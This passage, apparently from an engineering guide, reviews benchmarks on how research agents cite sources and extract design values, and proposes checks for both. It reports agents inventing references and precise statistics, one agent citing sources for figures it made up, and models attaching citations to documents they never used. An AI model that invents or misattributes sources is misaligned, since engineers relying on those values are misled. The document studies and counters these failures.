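The archive can also help explain why an address failed. About two thirds of the failed addresses from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, so the agent had probably found those addresses through an outdated search index. An engineer may still be able to read the value in the archived copy. None of the failed addresses from four of OpenAI's simpler models had archived copies, which suggests that the models made up those addresses.

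Rao and colleagues then gave their checking tool, urlhealth, to three models answering 435 questions. The share of addresses that didn't resolve fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude. A separate breakdown lists 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented. This is consistent with the 0.6 percent figure only if the breakdown includes addresses the model proposed and later replaced.

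The tool worked less well with GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, which called it but kept returning flagged addresses. Some 48 invented addresses persisted through as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5 percent of the addresses in the final answers weren't live. The software that runs the agent could avoid this by deleting flagged addresses itself.

The tool also left 10 to 20 percent of addresses undetermined, mostly because sites blocked or limited automated requests. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 undetermined addresses in an automated browser, 11 percent were dead, 32 percent showed a working page and 57 percent led to a paywall or block on a working site. They conclude that 89 percent weren't dead. That figure seems too high, because a site may block automated requests even for an address that never existed. Many of the blocks came from academic publishers, whose papers are likely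 to contain design values. A DOI lookup helps because the registry's record is available even when the publisher's page isn't.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents may invent fewer addresses. The way to tell a dead page from an invented one doesn't depend on which model produced the address.

### How well detection tools work

Several programs now check whole reference lists. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five of them on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were real and correct, and 33 had a problem, such as an invented title, the wrong authors or a DOI that didn't resolve.

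| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef flagged 75 percent of the correct references and 73 percent of the problem ones, so its flags did not help distinguish between them on this test. It is designed for papers in a format used in computational linguistics, which may explain some of its errors. HalluCiteChecker searches only the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, which contain few engineering journals, so it would probably flag many real references in an engineering report.

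The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Badalova and Mayr blame many of the errors on faulty extraction of references from PDFs and on gaps in the databases. An agent that outputs its references as structured data would avoid the extraction errors.

The results also depend on what counts as an alarm. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, who developed RefChecker, count only works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong authors. They ignore a wrong year or venue and search the web again before deciding. Under this definition, usually less than 1 percent of the references at four major computer-science conferences were suspect. One scan cost about four cents per paper. Applying a stricter definition to the same tool's warnings would produce many more alarms.

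Language models can also detect faulty references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on a mixture of correct and faulty references. Without any lookup, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent of the faulty ones and flagged 15 percent of the correct ones, while GPT-5.1 caught 84 percent and flagged 41 percent. With access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, GPT-5.1 caught 97 percent, but its false alarm rate rose to 48 percent because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one index had no match, and real papers are often missing from one of the three.

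Kim and colleagues recommend raising an alarm only when several sources lack the work or a record contradicts the reference. If only one source lacks it, they recommend that a person check the reference. They also tried a two-step system in which a rule-based program settles the clear cases and a model checks the rest. The best version caught 99 percent of faulty references and flagged 3.7 percent of correct ones. They treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

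*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) reports a pilot in which Claude Sonnet 5 caught all ten invented references in a list of 100, and Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine. The paper doesn't report how many real references the models also flagged, so readers can't tell how likely a flagged reference is to be invented.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 references are invented. A tool catches 95 percent of the invented references and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones. It then raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, because there are 9,900 real references to make mistakes on:

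share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

Catching all 100 invented references would raise the share of flagged references that are invented to only 17 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 49 percent. For a long list of mostly real references, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching a few more invented ones.

An engineer needs a rough idea of how often an agent invents references before deciding how much to trust the tool's alarms and passes. In the search test by Romanov and colleagues, 45 percent of Qwen3.7-Plus's references were invented. If the same tool checked a list with that share of invented references, 94 percent of its alarms would be correct. But about 4 percent of the references that passed would also be invented, compared with about 0.05 percent in the first example.

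Audits can flag far more references than turn out to be invented. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30, about 6 percent, after manual checks. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reports that 939 of 5,514 citations in surveys of AI research were "phantoms", but attributes 737 of them to garbled text from PDFs. Only 48, less than 1 percent of all the citations, resembled nothing in the databases.

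The machine-learning conference ICLR screened 19,525 submissions for invented references for its 2026 meeting. According to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026), software extracted the references and checked them against several bibliographic databases and a web search. The software had a "significant false positive rate", partly because it flagged papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, therefore reviewed the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked every one again. At least three people looked at each submission with flagged references. The conference rejected submissions with confirmed invented references and let authors appeal.

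ICLR doesn't report the false-alarm rate or how many of its 779 rejections for rule violations were due to references, so its process is more useful as an example of how to organise a check than as evidence of how accurate one is. An engineering team with a dozen references could use the same process, with software flagging suspect references and a person making the final decision.

### Old reports, standards and theses

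A failed search is strong evidence that a work doesn't exist only if the index would almost certainly contain it if it did. In the BibTeX experiment, 11 percent of database lookups for real journal and conference papers found nothing. The share was 7 percent in materials science and 15 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Janse van Rensburg (2025) used an agent to check references in published PLOS articles against three databases, and the agent verified 91.7 percent on average.

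Coverage is likely to be worse for the older documents that engineers use. A technical report from the 1950s may have only a report number, and a thesis may be listed only in its university's library. An index of journal articles may not contain a standard's designation or edition. İlter acknowledges that the method used in that audit can't distinguish a technical report that no index covers from one that doesn't exist.

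To see how much this matters, suppose an index contains 97 percent of recent journal articles but only 30 percent of old reports, and that 1 percent of the references to each are invented. If a search for an article finds nothing, the chance that the article is invented is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 25%

For a report, the 0.03 becomes 0.70, and the chance is only 1.4 percent. Searching a second index hardly changes that chance if it leaves out the same reports.

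A better place to search second is the catalogue of whoever issued the document: the standards body, the research agency or the university library. The search should include the report number as well as the title, since the agent may have shortened or translated the title. If no copy turns up, the engineer can reject the value without deciding whether the document exists, because nobody can check its conditions without a copy. ICLR, by contrast, had to decide whether authors had cited something that doesn't exist.

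## Checking that the source supports the claim

In tests of recent agents, citations to real works that didn't contain the claim were far more common than dead links.

### How a real paper fails to support a claim

The table gives five ways this can happen, with invented examples.

| Problem | What the agent writes | What the cited paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| It says something else | "The adhesive withstands 180 °C." | 180 °C is the temperature at which the adhesive cures. |
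| It says it more weakly | "Shot peening doubles the alloy's fatigue life." | Life doubled in two of five specimens, and the researchers call the result preliminary. |
| It repeats another author's result | "The researchers measured a yield strength of 880 megapascals." | The introduction quotes 880 from an earlier paper. |
| It states an assumption | "Tests give a friction coefficient of 0.15." | The researchers assumed 0.15 for a simulation. |
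| It supports half the sentence | "The coating resists seawater and abrasion." | The researchers tested the coating only in seawater. |

In the third and fourth rows, the paper and the report give the same number, so a quick look seems to confirm the claim. The reader has to check where in the paper the number appears. Retrieval may make the third problem more common. Li and colleagues point out that it often favours passages from introductions and abstracts, and researchers usually summarise other people's results in introductions.

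### How often citations fail

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 100 research tasks in 22 fields. One model extracted the cited statements from each report, merged duplicates and judged whether the cited page supported each statement. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 303 questions, more than half of them on debated topics such as alternative energy. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models separately on links, relevance and factual support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source multi-agent systems and traced each error to the agent that introduced it.

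| Test | Systems and date | What the score counts | Range (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Four deep research agents, April and May 2025 | Cited statements that the page supports | 78–90 |
| Du and colleagues | Twelve models with search, May 2025 | The same | 39–94 |
| Venkit and colleagues | Five deep research agents, August 2025 | Citations whose page supports the statement | 50–79 |
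| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models, May 2026 | Sentences that the page supports, including uncited ones just before a citation | 39–77 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems, August 2026 | Sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one | 7–59 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an ordinary search tool scored the 94 percent. Among the deep research agents that Du and colleagues tested, Perplexity's scored highest (90 percent) and OpenAI's lowest (78 percent). In the test by Venkit and colleagues, OpenAI's agent scored highest (79 percent) and Gemini's lowest (50 percent in the paper's results table, but 40 percent in its text).

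Onweller and colleagues found that a cited page can load and be on the right topic without supporting the claim. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were on topic. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 48 percent of its cited sentences had factual support. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 77 percent.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, also reports fairly low scores, but they cover more than citations. Deep research systems scored between 42 and 71 percent overall, and Perplexity's own system came first. Only about 12 percent of the grading criteria concern citations, and these mainly check whether a report cites the right primary documents. Perplexity built the tasks from requests that had left users dissatisfied, so they are probably harder than average.

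### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from which sentences each test counts. Suppose a report has 100 sentences that need a source. Fifty have a citation, and the cited source supports 45 of them. The report scores 90 percent on a test that counts only cited sentences and 45 percent on one that counts all 100. Onweller and colleagues also apply each citation to the uncited sentences just before it. If the sources support 15 of the 50 uncited sentences, the report scores 60 percent by that method.

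AI-Q, a real open-source system from Nvidia, shows the same effect, with a citation precision of 88 percent but a recall of 65 percent on 50 questions. *DREAM* (2026) reports a more extreme case. An open-source agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58 out of 100 for factuality but less than 5 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely attached its claims to particular sources.

Inaccessible pages also affect the scores. Venkit and colleagues couldn't read about 15 percent of the pages and left them out. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link. Hirsch and colleagues avoid the problem by using the text the agent retrieved, so later changes to a page don't affect their scores either. An engineer should save this text too, in case the page changes or becomes inaccessible.

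The judges also differ in how closely they match human verdicts. On 100 statements, Du and colleagues' judge matched 96 percent of the human "support" verdicts and 92 percent of the "not support" verdicts. Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their judge and human annotators, which they call moderate agreement. With a judge that weak, a difference of a few points between two agents is little evidence that one is better.

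These differences make it hard to say whether citations have improved since 2025. Perplexity's agent scored 90 percent in one test and 58 percent in another a few months later, but the tests used different questions and judges, and the agent itself may have changed. A company choosing between agents should therefore run them on its own questions, with the same judge and the same way of counting.

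### More reading, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could search or open a page. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, meaning that a model with many sources mixes up which fact came from which source.

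That seems likely, but the counting method may exaggerate the effect. If a longer report has more uncited sentences before each citation, the test checks all of them against a source the model may not have cited for them.

The experiment by Hirsch and colleagues supports the explanation that summarising many documents at once overloads the model. In the MS-Agent system, the component that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 percent of sampled sentences. The corresponding component in AI-Q, which summarised all the documents from a search together, made mistakes in 62 percent. The two systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. Still, it makes sense for the agent to search widely for a design value, read each paper in a separate step, and combine the results only after each value has its own quotation.

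### Which agent made the mistake

In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, *searcher* agents summarise web pages, *researcher* agents turn the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. A fact can change or lose its citation whenever one agent passes it to another.

The tracing starts with an unsupported sentence in the final report and looks at everything the orchestrator received. The method distinguishes four errors:

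- *Hallucination*: nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports the sentence, but only through text that had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

If the orchestrator made none of these errors, the method applies the same test to the agent that wrote the supporting text, and so on until it finds an error or reaches the original document.

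In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports were traced to the orchestrator, and about 30 percent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The tracing method probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent invents a number and the orchestrator then drops the number's citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. The researcher agent made mistakes in 71 percent of sampled sentences, compared with 31 percent for the orchestrator, so it needs attention too.

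Hallucinations made up 95 percent of the errors from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model. It repeatedly cited sources for precise statistics it had invented, which is about the worst fault an agent can have when looking for design values.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. In one, they replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each fix raised recall from about 65 percent to 70 percent, but the standard errors are three to four points, so some of the gain could be due to chance. Precision rose from 88 percent to 94 percent with the extracts and to 91 percent with the instruction. The test covered only running text, not tables, where many design values appear.

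### Citations added after the answer

A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model also retrieved the document and the document influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, the citation is *post-rationalised*.

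Some systems are designed to write an answer without citations and then search for documents to attach to it. Others write the answer and citations together, but the model may still not have used the documents it cites. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalised, meaning that the model cited a document it hadn't used to produce the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control they consider necessary and found a lower rate of post-rationalisation, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the model they started from, and one did so slightly more often. This makes sense, because an agent earns the same reward for a correct answer whether it read the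 answer or remembered it.

Post-rationalisation, where a model generates a value from its training and then finds a source to cite for it, can also produce wrong citations. If the model generates "180 °C" for an adhesive, it may cite any paper on the adhesive that contains "180 °C", even one that gives it as the curing temperature and not the property being looked up.

Even a correct citation can cause trouble if the model got the value from a different source and one of the two is later corrected or withdrawn. Suppose a model learned from an old datasheet that a composite's thermal conductivity is 5.6 W/m·K, then cited a journal article that gives the same figure. If the manufacturer withdraws the datasheet, an engineer who searches the source records for that datasheet will find nothing, because the records list only the article. If the journal instead corrects the figure to 4.6 and the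 engineer runs the agent again, the model may repeat 5.6 from its training data and cite the corrected article as support.

To test whether the model took a number from the passage or from memory, an engineer can change the number in a copy of the passage, say from 5.6 to 6.5, and ask the question again. If the answer is still 5.6, the model did not take it from the passage. A more permanent solution is to have the agent save a quotation and then have ordinary code copy the number from it into the design. The model might still choose a quotation because it matches a remembered number, but the value in the design would at least come from the recorded source.

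### Human authors misquote too

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) defines a quotation error as a reference that does not support the claim it is cited for. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations in medical journals contain an error. Major errors appeared in 11.9 percent of quotations and minor errors in 11.5 percent. The total error rate varied a lot between studies, and the lowest estimate was 6.7 percent.

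Published authors make this many errors, so it would be unfair to expect an agent to make none. These figures can't be used to judge whether agents are better or worse than people, because the studies cover medical articles and count errors differently from the agent benchmarks. Engineering papers may also have a different error rate.

Like invented references, these errors can reach an agent's report when the agent accurately copies a faulty review. Indirect references, in which an author cites a paper that only repeats someone else's finding, made up less than a sixth of the quotation problems in the 2015 review, so checking only for them would miss most of the errors.

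### Checking one claim at a time

The following check covers all five problems in the first table:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Require an exact quotation for each claim, with its page, table or section.
3. Have ordinary code search the document for the quotation.
4. Ask a separate model whether the quoted passage *entails* the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is.
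5. If the passage takes the result from another work, open that work and return to step 2.

The sentence "The composite conducts 5.6 W/m·K and keeps this conductivity after 1,000 hours in humid air" contains one claim about conductivity and another about ageing. A paper that measured only fresh samples can support the first claim but not the second. If the judge checks the whole sentence at once, it may accept both claims because the number matches.

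The search in step 3 catches invented quotations with little computation. The code should treat different kinds of space, line break and hyphen as equal, since these often change when software extracts text from a PDF. It should not ignore decimal points or minus signs. If the search fails, the agent can use the error message to try again, as in the method of Hirsch and colleagues. After a few failures, the software should hold the claim for a person to check, since the quotation may be real but the scan poor.

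A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the document. The judge in step 4 also needs some surrounding text, because an extract can leave out a sentence that qualifies it. Hirsch and colleagues found missing context in 4 to 6 percent of extracts. In the friction example, the quotation might be "a friction coefficient of 0.15", while the researchers explain in the previous sentence that they assumed the value.

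*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares deep research reports, gives useful instructions for such a judge. The judge can answer that the source supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or provides too little material. A source that supports only one component of the claim counts as partial support. A page that the software couldn't open doesn't count as a contradiction, and neither does a result under different operating conditions. The judge may not use a second source to justify the original citation. If a value is missing from the cited paper and appears in another, the value may be right, but the citation is wrong and the engineer should replace it.

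These judges make mistakes. The method used by Hirsch and colleagues matched human verdicts on 76 percent of 50 sentences. A yes-or-no question should be easier, because that task had six possible answers and the human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other. The judge tested by Du and colleagues did better on a yes-or-no question, though 100 statements give only a rough estimate.

How far a pass can be trusted depends on how often the agent errs, as with the tools that detect invented references. With a judge as good as the one Du and colleagues used, about 2 percent of the claims that pass would still be unsupported if a fifth of all claims lacked support, and about 8 percent if half did. For a single value that a design depends on, a person can also read the passage.

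Step 5 requires some judgment about where to stop. The original measurement is in the work whose authors describe their own samples and test method. For the yield strength of 880 megapascals, the engineer would follow the reference in the introduction and might find that the number in the earlier paper came from a handbook. The source record should then cite the handbook and list the papers that led to it. If the references don't lead to a source, the number counts as assumed.

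## Extracting a number with its units and conditions

A current model usually copies the number correctly when it has the right paper open. It is more likely to misidentify the sample the number belongs to or the method used to measure it.

### Seven models and 18 papers

Romanov and colleagues tested extraction on 18 of the 19 papers from their search test. An expert wrote a detailed prompt, and seven models each read every paper five times. The papers contained 39 sets of measurements. For each set, the models had to report two binding constants and five facts about the experiment: the species, temperature, magnesium concentration, measurement method and preparation (the form of the protein tested, such as purified or inside a muscle fibre).

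The models did far better on the two constants (99.0 and 99.8 percent right) than on the preparation (80.7 percent). The figures for the constants probably leave out measurements that a model missed. With those counted as errors, the three best models averaged about 97 percent on the constants and the other four 93 percent. GPT-5.5 found 99.5 percent of the expected measurements and scored 99.5 percent on the constants, so it seems to have got almost every number right once it had found the measurement.

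Some papers were much harder than others, though not always for the same models. Opus 4.7 scored zero on a 1987 paper where Kimi K2.6 scored 94 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17 percent on another where GPT-5.5 got everything right. In the hardest papers, the experimenters had measured the same constant by two methods, or the text gave one value while the tables listed others that sometimes contradicted it. The two scanned papers mentioned earlier also had corrupted exponents. A lost superscript, for instance, turns 10⁶ into 106.

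The models also returned data that nobody had asked for. Opus produced 1.9 extra rows for each expected one, and Kimi produced 3.6. Most of the extra data was real data from the paper that didn't answer the question, so a person would have to sort through it.

The comparison also exposed mistakes in the human reference table, including a wrong factor for converting one constant into the other, a temperature of 25 °C that should have been "room temperature", and magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong measurements. These were easy to spot because almost all the models' outputs differed from the table. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that the models and the human reviewers both made.

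In a follow-up on eight of the papers, the models wrote their own prompts. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy fell from 95.6 to 90.3 percent, but its accuracy on the constants fell by only about one point. Across all the models, accuracy on the measurement method fell most, by 27.5 points. An expert with limited time to write a prompt would probably gain most by explaining the conditions.

### Identifying the sample

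Chong and Colindres (2026), in *LitXBench*, set a harder task, using 19 papers on alloys with 1,426 measurements. The models had to list every material in a paper, how the researchers made it, its microstructure and all its measured properties. The benchmark scores them by F1, calculated from precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted only tensile strengths, for example, its precision was 0.83 and its recall was 1.00, which gives an F1 of 0.91. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high score by returning every number in the paper.

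The best F1 for the full task was 0.80, also from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored between 0.88 and 0.95 when extracting one property at a time, with the highest score for hardness. An engineer who needs one design value has this easier task, but the 0.95 is not evidence that a model gets the conditions right, because the single-property task didn't require it to reconstruct how each sample was made.

Two samples with the same composition can have very different properties if they were processed differently. The benchmark contains 101 materials but only 68 compositions. In one paper, the researchers made two samples of the same alloy by pressing powder at different pressures. If a database identifies materials by composition alone, it will contain two sets of properties for this alloy and no way to tell which belongs to which sample. Even the composition may be uncertain, because a paper may give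 the intended recipe and not the composition measured afterwards, as Sundaram and colleagues point out.

Chong and Colindres also tested an extraction system called KnowMat2. GPT-5.2 scored 0.43 inside KnowMat2 and 0.73 without it, and they attribute much of the gap to the system organising its data by composition. Matching values to samples is difficult even when the values are known. When they supplied all the correct measurements and processing steps in jumbled order, the best model reassembled them with an F1 of 0.92.

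Property names cause a similar problem. Fracture strain is how far a sample has deformed when it breaks. Two of the papers report a "fracture strain", but in one the researchers stretched the sample and in the other they compressed it. The results aren't comparable, and an agent that records both only as "fracture strain" omits the information needed to tell them apart.

The benchmark avoids this with a fixed list of names, in which tensile and compressive fracture strain are separate entries. It's best to choose the name while the model can still read the paper. In KnowMat2, one model correctly extracted a yield strength from a compression test but labelled it only "yield strength". A second model, working from that label, classified it as tensile.

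A fixed list can't correct a paper that uses the wrong name for a property. One table in the benchmark labels its values "fracture strain", but the stress-strain curves in the same paper show that they are the strains at maximum stress. Chong and Colindres gave the models only text and tables, so the models could not have detected the error.

### Reading a value from a figure

Some values appear only in figures. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the papers it covers don't give compressive strength in a table, and that most of these probably show it in a figure.

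*PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately 16 models read figures from biology preprints whose authors had also published the underlying data. Each of the 1,119 questions asked for one value, such as the height of a bar. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5 percent of the true value on 87.5 percent of questions and within 2 percent on 73.8 percent. The researchers chose clear targets, so crowded engineering plots may be harder to read.

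Models often reported the nearest labelled mark on the axis instead of estimating a value between marks. One bar had a value of 4.99 and visibly extended past the last label, 4, but eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4.

Logarithmic axes are another common source of error, because equal distances on them represent equal ratios. If a factor of ten takes up d millimetres on the page, a reading that is off by e millimetres changes the value by a factor of

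10^(e/d)

On a logarithmic axis where each factor of ten spans 40 millimetres, a one-millimetre error changes the value by about 6 percent anywhere on the axis. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model answered 300 when the value was 252.59. Its answer was 19 percent too high, although the two points look close together on the plot.

*From Papers to Property Tables* describes a workflow for collecting data on spall strength, the tension at which a metal tears apart internally after a shock. The model first looks for each value in the text and tables. If the value isn't there, the model calculates it from other reported quantities, and if that is impossible, it reads the value from a figure. The reported accuracy, across 30 papers and 11,967 data points, was 94.9 percent for text and tables, 92.0 percent for calculated values and 83.5 percent for figures. The accuracy for figures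 is the least certain because only about 2 percent of the data points came from them.

The model made one of its worst errors on a plot with an axis multiplier in small print. It read the multiplier as 10⁵ instead of 10⁶, so every value it took from that plot was ten times too small.

The researchers also ran the same prompt on a second model. The two models agreed on 89 percent of the values from text and tables but only 48 percent of those from figures. The 48 percent probably exaggerates the problem, because two values counted as agreeing only if they were within 0.5 percent of each other, and two careful people reading the same plot could easily differ by more. But some differences were large. From one figure, Gemini 3 Pro read a spall strength of 0.45 gigapascals and Claude Opus 4.5 read 0.55.

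Models differ in how well they extract data from figures. *Beyond Text and Tables* (Roy, Grisan and colleagues, 2026) compared four inexpensive models on papers about piezoelectric ceramics, which produce a voltage when squeezed. The best model had an F1 of 0.97 and the weakest 0.71. The best score may be so high partly because the models only had to find one property and the composition it belonged to.

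Before reading a value from a figure, an agent should check whether the underlying data is published. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent answered 90.0 percent of 500 questions correctly from figures and 97.4 percent from the source tables, at about a quarter of the cost. They also found eight figures that didn't match their own source data, so it makes sense to compare the two when a value is important. If the figure is the only source, the agent should note this in the source record and estimate the reading error. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026), which describes a tool for reading figures in batches, advises users to check every extracted value against its figure.

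### From correct fields to correct records

A record is usable only if all its fields are correct, so accuracy is usually lower for whole records than for any single field. In *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked 120 records that a model had extracted from polymer papers.

| Field | Correct records (of 120) | Precision |
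|---|---|---|
| Sample | 120 | 1.000 |
| Property | 109 | 0.908 |
| Value | 113 | 0.942 |
| Unit | 113 | 0.942 |
| All four | 101 | 0.842 |

If errors in different fields were independent, the precision for complete records would be the product of the four:

1.000 × 0.908 × 0.942 × 0.942 ≈ 0.81

The measured figure, 0.842, is higher because errors tend to occur together. The 25 errors fell on only 19 records, whereas independent errors would be expected to affect about 23. A confusing sentence that leads a model to misread the value may also lead it to misread the unit.

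Because errors cluster, an error in one field is a reason to look closely at the others. But multiplying the precisions can also overestimate how many records are correct. If the 25 errors had all fallen on different records, only 95 of the 120 would have been correct, or 0.79. Only checking complete records shows how many are correct in every field. This audit didn't score test conditions such as temperature as a separate field, so some of the 101 correct records might still be unsafe to use in a design.

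### Checks on a single value

Several checks can catch a bad value without comparing it with other papers. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues describe theirs in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026). They developed them while building a database of electro-optic coefficients, which measure how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. Their software had stored an electric field of "5 kV/cm" as a temperature of 5 kelvin, and "below 50 K" as exactly 50. It had also recorded a coefficient of 110 when the source paper gave 15.5, because it picked up the "110" that describes a direction in the crystal.

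| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | A conductivity with no direction | A direction that the model guessed |
| Unit and dimension test | A value in W/m²·K, which measures heat transfer across a surface, entered as a conductivity | An inch-based unit recorded as a foot-based one |
| Physical bounds | A battery material with more capacity than its chemistry allows | A wrong value that is physically possible |
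| Conversion in code | A mistake in the model's arithmetic | A unit that the model misread |
| Recalculation from other quantities | An in-plane value recorded as through-thickness | An error in a paper that doesn't report the other quantities |
| Comparison within the paper | Two different values with identical conditions | A missing condition when the paper has only one value |

With *fixed fields*, the model must enter the material, direction, temperature and test method separately, or write "not found" for any it can't find. Software can then reject an incomplete record before anyone looks at the number.

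A *dimension test* checks that the unit measures the right kind of quantity. It can't distinguish between the inch-based and foot-based conductivity units in the earlier example, because both have the same dimensions. To prevent that error, the model should copy the unit exactly as printed, and ordinary code should look up the conversion factor and apply it. Manoj and colleagues found that their first system sometimes changed the unit label without changing the number. Keeping the original number and unit in the source record makes this easy to detect.

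*Physical bounds* are most useful when they come from an exact law. The greatest charge that a battery material can store, in milliampere-hours per gram, is

Q = nF / (3.6M)

where n is the number of electrons per formula unit, F is the Faraday constant (96,485 coulombs per mole) and M is the molar mass in grams. For lithium iron phosphate, n is 1 and M is about 158, so the limit is 170. If an agent extracts 1,700, something is wrong with the number, the unit or the material. Looser limits, such as the usual range for similar materials, should send a value to a person and not reject it automatically, because an unusual value may be correct.

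*Recalculation* can even recover a lost condition. Suppose an agent extracts a conductivity of 5.6 W/m·K and labels it "through the thickness". The same paper gives a through-thickness diffusivity of 0.505 mm²/s, a density of 1,500 kg/m³ and a specific heat of 1,100 J/kg·K. Conductivity is the product of the three:

k = 0.505 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,500 × 1,100 = 0.833 W/m·K

Even if each input were uncertain by 5 percent, the result would be uncertain by only about 9 percent. The 5.6 must therefore come from something else, most likely the in-plane direction. Manoj and colleagues flag a set of values if the mismatch exceeds three times its combined uncertainty.

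Misreading an input makes a recalculated value wrong. In the spall-strength study, the model used the right formula but misread a velocity of 54 metres per second as 48. The calculated stress is proportional to the velocity, so it was about 11 percent too low.

The last check in the table looks for records from one paper that have the same material and conditions but different values. Of 232 accepted records in the electro-optic database, 39 percent belonged to such groups, with values that differed by more than 10 percent. Each value may be a correct measurement, but the records lack the condition that explains the difference.

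Manoj and colleagues also audited 112 values from three papers that their software had already accepted. Thirty were defective. Simple checks of this kind caught 21 of them, most of which broke rules about which coefficients a crystal's symmetry allows, but the other nine passed every check. The system used GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors.

### Repeat runs and agreement between models

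Repeating the extraction and comparing the answers can also reveal errors. In the experiment by Romanov and colleagues, 76.4 percent of the extracted fields were right in all five runs and 4.4 percent were wrong in all five. The other 19.2 percent were right in some runs and wrong in others, so comparing runs can reveal these errors.

| Model | Worst run (percent) | Best run (percent) | Majority of five runs (percent) |
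|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.2 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 89.4 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 93.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.9 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.5 | 93.0 | 87.9 |

The majority column gives the share of fields that the model got right in at least three of the five runs. Kimi scored 89.0 percent, compared with an average of 82.5 percent for a single run, while Gemini showed no improvement over its single-run average. An engineer doesn't know in advance which run is the best, so the majority score is a fairer guide than the best run's score to what five runs can achieve.

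A separate experiment tested whether agreement among the models indicates that an answer is right. The same seven models checked ten papers on brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. For each paper, they answered 23 yes-or-no questions about reporting criteria, such as whether the study had sampled enough organoids. Two reviewers with PhD-level training answered the same questions and agreed on 79.1 percent of them. Romanov and colleagues used the questions on which the reviewers agreed to score the models' majority answers.

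| Split between five runs of one model | Majority answer matched the reviewers (percent) |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 93.2 |
| 4 to 1 | 65.0 |
| 3 to 2 | 55.2 |

With two possible answers, 55.2 percent is little better than chance. If even one run gives a different result, that is a good reason to have a person check the answer. These percentages come from judgments about a whole paper, though, and may differ for extracted numbers.

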